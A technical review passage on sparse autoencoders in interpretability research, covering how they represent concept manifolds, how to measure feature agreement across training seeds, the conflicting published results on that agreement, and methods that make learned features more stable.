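*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a concept manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point. In shattering, each atom covers its own region, with little overlap. In dilution, many overlapping atoms cover each region, and no small group can reconstruct the whole manifold.

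The paper proves that good reconstruction implies capture if the shape's subspace has exactly as many atoms as dimensions and no two atoms in the dictionary are too similar. For a circle, this requires exactly two atoms in its plane and an absolute cosine below one third between every pair of atoms in the dictionary. The proof uses an idealised solver that allows negative coefficients. The theorem doesn't cover a ReLU code for a circle centred on the origin, because nonnegative coefficients require at least three atoms in the plane to represent the whole circle, and among any three there is a pair with an absolute cosine of at least one half.

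In practice, the SAEs diluted the shapes across many atoms. The researchers trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, including Matryoshka SAEs, and for each shape added atoms one at a time in order of how much they explained. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of atoms exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupied. In the case of calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that fired on every tenth year, following the final digit, and others that carried information about the decade, but no single latent gave the year.

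Since the atoms that cover a shape can point in quite different directions, cosine similarity is a poor way to group them. The paper instead looks at which latents fire together. It records each latent as $s_i = 1$ if active and $-1$ if not, and fits an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i a_i s_i\Big).$$

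The terms $a_i$ account for how often each latent fires, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct association between two latents after controlling for the others. Within a group, mostly positive values of $J_{ij}$ indicate capture, mostly negative values indicate shattering, and a mixture indicates dilution.

Of five measures compared, these associations and a simpler measure of firing together most clearly separated latents for days, colours and temperature, while cosine similarity failed. The comparison used only three latents per concept, chosen using labels, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works on a whole dictionary. Without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and suggested a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

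For continuous concepts, the estimand should therefore be the subspace, or the position along the shape, instead of a single atom. A comparison of different SAEs supports this choice, because their individual atoms matched poorly but their codes gave very similar coordinates along the same shapes. Another solution would be a model that fits curved shapes directly. Existing SAEs don't do this, and recovering shapes from their latents afterwards is unreliable when latents respond to several things.

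### Many concepts per latent and many latents per concept

The cases so far each break the one-to-one match between concepts and latents in a different way. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the match more generally by treating both as sets of inputs. A concept is the set of inputs to which it applies, and a latent is the set of inputs on which it fires. Finding a latent for a concept and finding a label for a latent are then different problems. In the paper's illustration, latents 1, 2 and 4 all fire on every picture of a tiger, but "tiger" is an incomplete label for latent 4 because it also fires on cars.

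Requiring several latents to fire at once can exclude the cars, and the paper examines which concepts such a combination can pick out exactly. For ReLU SAEs, the answer depends on the concept's convex hull, the smallest set that contains its activations and the line segment between any two points in the set. One latent can be enough only if this hull doesn't touch the hull of all other activations. The condition for a combination is weaker, requiring that the concept's hull not contain any of the other activations.

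Suppose the seven days form separate clusters around a circle. One latent can detect Tuesday, because a flat boundary can separate it from the other days. No single latent can detect "Tuesday or Friday", because other days lie on both sides of that pair. Two latents can detect the pair by both being active, if one is inactive only on Wednesday and Thursday and the other only from Saturday to Monday. Now suppose that "some unspecified day" sits at the centre of the circle. No set of latents that must all be active can detect "a named day" without also detecting the unspecified one, because the centre lies inside the convex hull of the seven clusters.

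Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting features can't always separate related concepts, but their result applies only to latents that must all fire together. If each day of the week has its own latent, checking whether any of the seven fires would easily detect "a named day". This is also the right way to detect a split or absorbed concept. In addition, the theorems show that suitable latents can exist, but not that training finds them.

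Their framework leads to a simple check on a trained SAE, which is to list every latent that fires on all examples of the concept, then collect all the inputs on which every listed latent fires. These latents can't be used to distinguish the concept's examples from any other inputs in that collection. Absorption makes the strict version fragile, because the main latent drops off the list if it fails to fire on even one example, such as "short". It is more practical to score each latent, or combination of latents, by how many examples it misses and how many false matches it includes.

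These scores describe only what makes a latent fire, so they can't show that it has a consistent effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent from Gemma-2-2B's activations in many contexts, and the resulting output changes rarely shared a direction. This held for ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs. When concepts and latents have a many-to-many relation, researchers should report the group of latents for each concept and the range of inputs for each latent, and treat a one-word label as shorthand for that evidence.

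## Measuring agreement between training runs

Trained SAEs don't meet the assumptions of the uniqueness theorems, so researchers measure agreement directly by training the same SAE with different random seeds and comparing the dictionaries. One group found that two runs shared 30% of their features, while another reported an average similarity of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the difference comes from how each group scored the matches and trained the SAEs.

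### Matching the atoms

The seed sets an SAE's initial weights and, in many training programs, the order of the data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) gave every run the same data in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. Measuring how much the dictionary would change with a new sample of text would require separate runs on separate samples. Paulo and Belrose also learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement among those SAEs may partly reflect their common starting point.

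The numbering of latents is arbitrary, so researchers first have to match the atoms from one run to those from the other. They compute the cosine similarity between every atom in run A and every atom in run B. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Nearest-neighbour matching takes less computation and pairs each atom in A with the most similar atom in B, even if several atoms in A share a partner.

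Suppose run A has two nearly identical atoms for French, whose cosines with run B's only French atom are 0.95 and 0.90. Run B's other atom is for medicine and has a cosine of 0.10 with both. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both of A's atoms with B's French atom, for an average of 0.93. One-to-one matching has to pair one of A's atoms with the medicine atom, which lowers the average to 0.53. Nearest-neighbour matching also depends on direction, since matching B's atoms to A's gives an average of 0.53.

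In practice the two methods usually agree. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of matched features hardly changed when they switched from one to the other. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found an overlap of 0.978 between the sets of features that the two methods matched. The main practical difference is running time, which for one-to-one matching grows with the cube of the dictionary size. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, report that one-to-one matching took a few hours on a multi-core processor for two dictionaries of 65,536 atoms.

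### Scoring the matches

The simplest score is the average similarity of the matched pairs. For two dictionaries of $m$ atoms, it is

$$\text{MCC}(D, D') = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|\cos\big(D_j, D'_{\pi(j)}\big)\right|,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* calls this the dictionary cosine similarity. Song and colleagues average it over all pairs of runs and call the result the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). With nearest-neighbour matching, the corresponding average is the mean maximum cosine similarity.

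Very different sets of matches can have the same average. If 60% of atoms have matches at 0.95 and the rest at 0.40, the average is 0.73, the same as if every atom had a match at 0.73. Many researchers therefore report the share of atoms whose match exceeds a threshold, usually 0.7. That share is 60% in the first case and 100% in the second.

A threshold of 0.7 is more lenient than it sounds, because it allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees between two atoms. At that angle, only 49% of one atom's squared length lies along the other. Matching also isn't transitive, since an atom in run B can match atoms in runs A and C that are at right angles to each other.

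With more than two runs, researchers can score each feature separately. Gerasimov and colleagues pick one run as the anchor and estimate a reappearance probability for each of its features, which is the chance that another run contains a close match. If there are $N$ other runs with dictionaries $D^{(1)}, \dots, D^{(N)}$, the estimate for feature $i$ is

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(D_i, D^{(r)}_j\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

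All of these scores concern atoms. Codes need their own score, because two dictionaries can agree while their encoders activate different latents. After matching the atoms, let $S$ and $S'$ be the sets of latents that two runs activate on the same input. Their overlap is the intersection over union,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap S'|}{|S \cup S'|}.$$

If each run activates 40 latents and 30 of them correspond, the two sets contain 50 distinct latents, so the overlap is 30/50, or 0.6. Two random sets of 40 from a dictionary of 16,384 would have an overlap of about 0.001. The overlap expected by chance is higher in real SAEs because some latents fire far more often than others.

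### Agreement by chance

In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. But matching looks for the best of many candidates, so the null is the largest cosine a random atom can expect to find. With $F$ candidates in $d$ dimensions, a common approximation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 16{,}384}{768}} \approx 0.16.$$

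This formula slightly overestimates the expected value, which is closer to 0.14. One-to-one matching of random dictionaries gives a slightly lower average, because each atom can be matched only once. In either case, a cosine of 0.7 is far above what chance would produce if atoms were equally likely to point in any direction.

Atoms trained on real activations, however, tend to point in the directions in which those activations vary most. If a dictionary's atoms effectively occupied only 100 dimensions, a random atom and its best match among 16,384 would have a cosine similarity of nearly 0.4. A fairer null baseline would use random atoms with the same covariance as the activations, or SAEs trained on a network with random weights.

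A chance baseline is even more important in small synthetic tests. Song and colleagues generated data from 16 true atoms in 8 dimensions and compared each SAE's dictionary with the true atoms. A TopK SAE scored 0.97 and a standard ReLU SAE scored 0.63. By a rough calculation, two random sets of this size would score about 0.6, so the ReLU SAE did little better than chance, while the TopK SAE clearly recovered the atoms.

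In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives the random null, the agreement expected by chance, from the statistics of the largest inner product and reports that it predicts simulated values to within 0.03%. Liu then expresses agreement as a multiple of this null. On a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement between TopK dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the null. On Pythia-410M, a larger language model, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the null after long training.

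These multiples are hard to compare across networks, because a cosine can't exceed 1. In the arithmetic network the null is about 0.30, so even identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times chance. An alternative is to rescale the score $s$ by the room above the null $s_0$:

$$\frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0} = \frac{0.73 - 0.30}{1 - 0.30} \approx 0.61.$$

This equals 0 for random dictionaries and 1 for identical ones, whatever the number of dimensions.

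*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, a study presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, found the same delay. With limited computing time and a stored set of activations, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between dictionaries was still within 1.5% of the random null. Longer training raised the similarity of the atoms, but agreement in the latents' activity and effects lagged behind. A flat reconstruction curve is therefore no sign that a dictionary has settled. The study recommends reporting four results together:

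- reconstruction;
- atom similarity relative to a null;
- agreement between activations on held-out inputs;
- a check against known features or a downstream task.

High agreement can also be temporary. Some training programs reset latents that have stopped firing, and in Liu's experiments this raised the similarity between runs to 0.888 at epoch 10. The similarity then fell below that of runs without resets. Researchers should measure agreement at several points late in training so that they don't mistake such a spike for convergence.

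The ICML study also treats comparisons between pairs of runs as dependent. Nine runs give 36 pairs, but every run appears in eight of them, so one unusual run affects eight scores at once. Dividing the spread of the 36 scores by $\sqrt{36}$ would make the error bar too narrow. A simple remedy is the jackknife. Leave out each of the $R$ runs in turn, recompute the average score $s_{(-r)}$ from the remaining pairs, and combine the results:

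$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{R-1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big(s_{(-r)} - \bar s\big)^2},$$

where $\bar s$ is the mean of the $s_{(-r)}$. With only three runs, this error bar is itself very uncertain.

### Conflicting results on SAE consistency

Paulo and Belrose first reported in January 2025 that SAEs trained with different seeds learn largely different features. They match the features of two SAEs once by their atoms and once by their encoder weights. Under their strict definition, a feature is shared only if both matchings give it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 30% of features were shared for a TopK SAE with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M.

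They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine. About 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each run, only $0.58^8 \approx 1.3\%$ would have been unmatched. Latents must therefore differ greatly in reproducibility, and an average over the dictionary describes few of them well.

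Some of the unmatched latents had good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model using that description could identify its activating examples with 86.5% accuracy. Its counterpart in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss interpretable features that another run finds.

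Song and colleagues were more optimistic. They trained seven types of SAE on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. TopK had the highest PW-MCC, at 0.82 on Pythia and 0.79 on Gemma, while the standard ReLU SAE scored 0.47 and 0.57. Similar atoms also had similar meanings. A language model rated the resemblance between the descriptions of matched latents from 1 to 10, and the average rose from 1.7 for the least similar atoms to 8.3 for the most similar, with 20 pairs sampled per group.

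The experiments on Pythia-160M differ in several ways:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Output of the sixth MLP | Residual stream at layer 8 |
| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Score | Share of features above 0.7 in both atoms and encoder weights | Average cosine of matched atoms |
| Choice of settings | One main configuration, then variations | The configuration with the highest PW-MCC |
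| Result for TopK | 42% | 0.82 |

Differences in scoring explain part of the conflict. For one pair of TopK runs, Song and colleagues report that 13,640 of 16,383 matched atoms (83%) had a cosine of at least 0.58. The share would be lower at a threshold of 0.7, and lower still if the encoder weights also had to agree. Gerasimov and colleagues used the same 0.7 threshold as Paulo and Belrose, comparing atoms alone, but still found a mean reappearance probability of about 0.75 for a TopK SAE of the same size on GPT-2, which is close to the optimistic result.

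Dictionary size also affects agreement. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, and their 30% figure comes from a dictionary eight times as large as the one Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M. One possible explanation is that larger dictionaries have more room for features that rarely fire, which agree less between runs. Song and colleagues found that the average similarity of matched atoms rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent. But larger dictionaries don't always agree less. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the dictionary size, the share of features that almost never reappear fell from 8% to 5% in layer 7 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in Pythia-160M.

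The two groups also disagree about which type of SAE is more stable, and their use of different scores can't easily explain this. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity, and earlier studies had found that small ReLU SAEs shared over 90% of their features. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more stable, but many latents in their ReLU SAEs rarely or never fired, and training does little to make such latents match across runs. If 40% of the latents were dead and had an average score of 0.1, the reported average of 0.47 would mean that the rest averaged 0.72. Their best ReLU result on Pythia-160M also came at the strongest sparsity penalty they tried, so a stronger penalty might have done better.

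Reporting a dictionary's stability together with how much of it is in use is one way to separate these effects. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) measures use as the share of atoms that are neither dead nor near-duplicates of another atom. Reporting both would distinguish a ReLU SAE with stable live latents and many dead ones from one whose live latents change with the seed.

Stability is also a risky way to choose the number of active latents. Song and colleagues recommend training with several values of $k$ and looking for high PW-MCC. In a synthetic test where every data point contained eight features, recovery of the true atoms peaked at $k = 8$. But on Pythia-160M the best value was 20, the smallest they tried, and both other groups also found TopK SAEs more stable at smaller $k$. Picking the most stable SAE could therefore set $k$ too low, where the latents absorb parts of correlated features. Song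 and colleagues warn that high consistency with poor reconstruction may mean the dictionary is reproducible but incomplete.

They describe PW-MCC as a practical lower bound on how well an SAE recovers the true features. The bound held in their synthetic data. For instance, with 160 latents for 80 true features, recovery was 0.95 and agreement between runs was only 0.77, because different runs used the spare latents differently. The bound can't hold in general, since feature absorption can produce the same wrong dictionary in every run.

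Paulo and Belrose conclude from the low overlap between runs that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a network uses. They attribute the variation to the many local optima of the SAE loss. Song and colleagues reply that even a pragmatic decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable, and that researchers should report consistency as routinely as reconstruction and sparsity. These positions are compatible, since a stable dictionary need not match the variables the network uses.

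### Reappearance across 96 runs

Gerasimov and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on individual features. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same billion tokens in the same order for every run. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. They used one run as the anchor, so each of its features could reappear in any of the other 95.

They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. In one of their tables, 52% of features are stable and 10% are unstable, while another gives 45% and 8% for the same network, layer and dictionary size. On the first set of figures, the remaining 38% must reappear in about 60% of the other runs on average to give the overall mean of 0.75. The distribution has peaks at both ends, but a large part of the dictionary is neither stable nor unstable.

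Unstable features mostly concern the surface of the text. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features, and "phrase" appears in 4%, compared with 32%. From the descriptions alone, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy in a test on 100 features. Unstable features also fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

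Removing unstable features has little effect. Unstable latents fire less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues set four of them to zero for every stable one. Judging by their average frequencies, the unstable latents they removed fired about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable ones. Even so, removing the stable latents reduced the explained variance far more and did more damage to GPT-2's next-word predictions when the researchers put the altered reconstruction back into the network.

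This is an average over ordinary web text, so it doesn't show that every unstable feature is unimportant. A feature that matters only in rare situations would barely affect either measure. Seeds can also change the result of a specific experiment. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) used SAE directions to intervene on a network for astronomical images. Changing only the seed moved the share of the effect recovered by up to 18.4 percentage points. All 15 dictionaries beat a random direction, but only two beat a simple difference of means. The paper concludes that a causal test of a dictionary with a single seed is uninformative.

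Unstable atoms are not scattered at random. Gerasimov and colleagues measure how many dimensions a group of atoms occupies by its effective rank. If $q_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of the matrix of atoms, divided by the sum of all the singular values, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \log q_k\Big).$$

This measure equals the full dimension if the atoms spread out evenly and is smaller if they concentrate in a few directions. It was 59–65% of the full dimension for unstable atoms and about 80% for equally large groups of stable atoms. The main directions of the unstable atoms in one run also captured the unstable atoms of other runs well, so the subspace they spanned stayed largely the same across seeds even though the individual atoms changed.

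This alone would be modest evidence, because an effective rank of 59–65% means 450–500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and even a random subspace of 450 dimensions captures 59% of a typical vector's squared length. A further test strengthens the case, in which a linear classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms in one run worked almost as well on another, with an F1 score of about 0.7. Labelling every atom unstable would score only about 0.18, so unstable atoms occupy a recognisable region.

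A synthetic experiment shows how this instability could arise. Gerasimov and colleagues placed 80 features in general positions in 32 dimensions and 20 more in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 had a reappearance probability of about 0.25, which is also the chance that two random directions in a plane lie within 45.6 degrees of each other. The SAEs recovered the plane, but the directions of their atoms within it varied arbitrarily with the seed. The researchers don't claim that all instability in real SAEs has this cause. Where it does, the subspace is a better estimand than the individual atoms.

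They also compared types of SAE on the same layer. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity at once.

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
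| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

This agrees with Paulo and Belrose that ReLU SAEs are more stable, although these SAEs reconstruct less well. The ReLU SAE needed 91 active latents to explain about as much variance (86%) as a TopK SAE with 32. It still had more stable features, 76% compared with 62%. Researchers can also raise stability by pooling reproducible features from several runs into a new dictionary.

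As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%. The share also varied by layer, with 22% of features unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3% at layer 10. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no latents were stable, although many still received high scores for their automatic descriptions. Checking whether features reappear across training runs can therefore detect a failure that the description scores miss.

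### How many reruns a claim needs

Few researchers can afford 96 runs, and a handful says little about any one feature. If a feature has reappearance probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the number of matches in $N$ reruns has a binomial distribution. The chance of matching every time is $p^N$. The lower end of the exact two-sided 95% interval is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

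$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/N}.$$

For five matches in five reruns, the lower bound is $p_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/5} \approx 0.48$, so this result is compatible with a feature that reappears only half the time. A feature with no matches in five reruns has an interval from 0 to 0.52, which overlaps the interval for five matches. With 95 matches in 95 reruns, the lower bound rises to 0.96.

A researcher who needs only a lower limit on $p$ can use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% on one side and replaces 0.025 with 0.05.

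| Matches in a row | Lower end of two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

To support a claim that $p$ is at least 0.95, we need $0.95^N \le 0.05$, which gives

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4.$$

That means 59 reruns without a miss. Even with 95 reruns, "stable" describes the observed rate and doesn't guarantee the underlying probability. A feature that reappears in 91 of 95 runs meets the 95% criterion, but the confidence interval for its probability of reappearing runs from about 0.90 to 0.99.

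These intervals apply to a feature that the researcher chose before looking at the reruns. Picking the features that matched most often makes them look more stable than they are. Among 1,000 features that each reappear half the time, about 31 will match in all five of five reruns by luck. A researcher might select a group of features from anywhere in a dictionary of 16,384 and want to claim with 95% confidence that every one has $p \ge 0.95$. With a simple correction for multiple comparisons, each selected feature would need to match in 248 reruns in a row.

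Information from the rest of the dictionary can make small numbers of reruns more useful. Suppose 52% of features have $p = 0.99$, 38% have $p = 0.6$ and 10% have $p = 0.01$, which roughly reproduces the pattern that Gerasimov and colleagues found. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a feature with five matches in five reruns belongs to the most stable group is

$$\frac{0.52 \times 0.99^5}{0.52 \times 0.99^5 + 0.38 \times 0.6^5 + 0.10 \times 0.01^5} \approx 0.94.$$

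This is much more encouraging than a lower bound of 0.48, but it depends on knowing the mix of stable and unstable features. The mix changes with the layer, the network and the type of SAE, so a researcher would have to estimate it for each dictionary. Reruns of the same SAE provide the data, because every rerun tests all 16,384 features.

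## Making learned features more stable

Training an SAE several times can show which features to trust, but it doesn't make the features vary less between runs. Researchers have tried to reduce this variation by restricting the directions atoms can take, by changing the SAE's codes, encoder or loss, and by combining several runs. Most of these changes increase agreement between runs in some settings, though the runs may only be making the same mistake more consistently. The changes also usually worsen reconstruction, require more computation or reduce coverage.

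### Building atoms from data

An ordinary SAE can place an atom anywhere in activation space, even far from every activation. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, instead build each atom as a weighted average of data points, an idea from a 1994 statistical method called archetypal analysis. In their relaxed version, atom $j$ is

$$D_j = \sum_i W_{ji}\,C_i + \Lambda_j, \qquad W_{ji}\ge 0,\quad \sum_i W_{ji}=1,\quad \lVert\Lambda_j\rVert\le\delta.$$

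The $C_i$ are fixed reference points. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the small corrections $\Lambda_j$. If $\delta=0$, every atom stays inside the convex hull of the reference points.

Using every activation as a reference point would be impractical, because 2,000 atoms and 250 million activations would need 500 billion weights. Fel and colleagues therefore group the activations into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres. This still leaves 64 million weights, compared with 1.5 million numbers in an ordinary dictionary of 2,000 atoms in 768 dimensions. Cluster centres are averages, so they miss the corners of the data's hull, and the corrections partly make up for this.

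On DINOv2, the relaxed version was far more stable than a TopK SAE and reconstructed activations almost as well. Convex matrix factorisation, an older method that also builds atoms from data points, was just as stable but reconstructed them much less accurately.

| Method | Variance explained | Average cosine of matched atoms, four runs | Highest cosine between two atoms in a dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
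| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.728 |
| Convex matrix factorisation | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.999 |
| Relaxed Archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.973 |

Some of this gain may come from how the method initializes its dictionary. In the published pseudocode, atom $j$ starts at cluster centre $j$, so runs that share cluster centres start with identical dictionaries. A stricter test would recompute the clusters for each run.

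The atoms also lie close together. A single direction accounts for about 17% of their total squared length, compared with 0.7% for the TopK SAE. This concentration raises the agreement expected by chance. The closest two atoms are 13 degrees apart, so close that noise can easily make the encoder pick the wrong one. So the atoms may be stable even though some of the codes remain ambiguous.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether SAEs recover known objects. They made collages of four objects, recorded a vision network's activations and trained SAEs with exactly one latent per object type. They measured how accurately the best latent for each object indicated its presence. On DINOv2, the TopK SAE scored 0.81 and the Archetypal SAE without corrections scored 0.95. The improvement is substantial, since the TopK SAE did little better than always answering "absent", which would score between 0.56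 and 0.80 depending on the number of object types. However, the test provides evidence about codes rather than atoms, and the researchers knew the right dictionary size.

Another test compared atoms with the directions that a vision network's final layer uses to recognise image classes. On ConvNeXt, the average best cosine was 0.17 for TopK and 0.56 for the relaxed version with about 32,000 atoms and $\delta=1$. With 512 atoms and the same $\delta$, the relaxed version scored 0.12, worse than TopK. The comparison may also favour atoms made from averages, since a classifier's direction for a class often lies close to that class's average activation.

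These results come from vision networks. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried Archetypal SAEs on text activations, they couldn't get competitive reconstruction and left the method out of their comparison. It is therefore unclear whether the gain carries over to language models.

### Signed codes and a better encoder

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* uses its identifiability theorem to motivate three changes to the TopK SAE and tests them by adding one at a time.

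The first change allows negative coefficients. A standard TopK SAE needs two opposite atoms to represent a direction along which activations vary both ways. The modified sparsifier keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, so one atom is enough.

The second change penalizes atoms that overlap when they are active together. This penalty pushes the eigenvalues in the approximate isometry condition towards 1. Computing it exactly for every input would be slow, so the training procedure estimates it with one random vector per input, which adds negligible time.

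The third change replaces the one-step encoder with five steps of the form

$$z^{(t)} = \sigma\big(Vz^{(t-1)} + W(x-b)\big), \qquad z^{(0)}=0.$$

To see why repetition helps, set $b=0$, $W=D^\top$ and $V=I-D^\top D$. The expression inside the sparsifier becomes

$$z^{(t-1)} + D^\top\big(x-Dz^{(t-1)}\big),$$

which is the previous code plus a correction for whatever it failed to reconstruct. A latent can therefore switch off once other latents have explained its part of the activation. In practice, training learns $V$ and $W$ instead of fixing them this way.

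Each column in the table adds one change to the previous one. Code overlap is the share of active latents that two runs have in common after matching.

| Data | Measure | TopK | Signed codes | Isometry penalty | Multistep encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, independent atoms | Dictionary cosine | 0.606 | 0.935 | 0.933 | 0.999 |
| | Code overlap | 0.113 | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | Dictionary cosine | 0.813 | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.797 |
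| | Code overlap | 0.398 | 0.631 | 0.526 | 0.375 |
| | Reconstruction error | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.148 |
| DINOv2 | Dictionary cosine | 0.836 | 0.862 | 0.846 | 0.807 |
| | Code overlap | 0.519 | 0.524 | 0.585 | 0.356 |
| | Reconstruction error | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.237 | 0.191 |

The baseline on Pythia shows why researchers need to measure the stability of codes as well as atoms. Its dictionaries look fairly stable, with an average cosine similarity of 0.813 between runs, but only 40% of the latents active in either of two runs on a given token are active in both.

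On synthetic data, the full set of changes nearly solves the problem. But the comparison puts TopK at a disadvantage because about half of the true coefficients are negative. An SAE with non-negative codes would need 8,192 atoms to represent 4,096 two-way directions, and TopK had only 4,096. Going from signed codes to the multistep encoder is a fairer test, and it raised the overlap from 0.487 to 0.997. When the true atoms came in clusters of similar directions, the full model's overlap was 0.873.

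On real activations, the multistep encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but was less stable than the TopK baseline. The paper attributes this to optimisation difficulties. Another possibility is that a more flexible encoder can reach more of the alternative codes that fit about equally well. No recipe was best on both networks. Signed codes gave the largest gain on Pythia but hardly changed the code overlap on DINOv2, where the isometry penalty helped more.

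To separate the dictionary's effect from the encoder's, the researchers also computed codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a solver that selects atoms one at a time. On synthetic data with independent atoms, the overlap for signed codes was 0.914 using the solver and only 0.487 using the SAE's own encoder, so the encoder was the bottleneck. On Pythia, the overlap was 0.398 using the solver and 0.631 using the encoder. The solver is imperfect, but this result raises the possibility that the simple encoders agree because they break ties in the same way, rather than because the dictionary determines the codes.

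The more stable codes also did no better on standard tests. All four versions detected concepts from a few latents with accuracy between 0.906 and 0.909. On a test of removing misleading correlations from a classifier, the TopK baseline scored 0.381 and the others scored between 0.293 and 0.348. The paper notes that this test sets latents to zero, which may favour TopK because zero has a clearer meaning when codes can't be negative.

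Training the multistep version on 512 million activations took about five hours, compared with about four for TopK. Memory could be a bigger obstacle for large dictionaries. An unrestricted matrix $V$ has 16.8 million entries for 4,096 latents, more than the encoder and dictionary combined, and would have about 17 billion for 131,072 latents.

### Changing the loss or the order of latents

The usual reconstruction loss gives little weight to directions in which activations vary only slightly, and errors there may leave atoms free to differ between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues tried giving these directions more weight. If $r$ is the reconstruction error of one activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, their loss is

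$$r^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-\alpha}r, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

At $\alpha=0$ the loss is ordinary squared error. At $\alpha=1$, with a small $\lambda$, an error of one standard deviation counts the same in every direction. Raising $\alpha$ could reduce the share of unstable features, but it substantially lowered the variance explained. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because explained variance weights errors as ordinary squared error does, and the new loss weights them differently.

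Another option is to order the latents, as Matryoshka SAEs do, because shuffling them then raises the loss. Results for such designs conflict. Gerasimov and colleagues found that HierarchicalTopK was more stable than TopK, but Song and colleagues found that a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK scored 0.63 on Pythia-160M, while ordinary BatchTopK scored 0.77.

Gerasimov and colleagues also describe two 2025 proposals whose developers report better consistency. One assigns latents to groups with different target firing rates and adjusts the encoder's biases to meet those targets. The other trains the SAE on text that the language model generated, because text from elsewhere can differ from what the model learned.

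### Combining several runs

Instead of making each run more stable, researchers can train several SAEs and use them together. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, study two ways to do this. In naive bagging, they train $J$ SAEs that differ only in their initial weights and average the reconstructions:

$$\hat x = \frac1J\sum_{r=1}^{J}\hat x^{(r)} = \sum_{r=1}^{J}\sum_i \frac{z_i^{(r)}}{J}D_i^{(r)} + \bar c,$$

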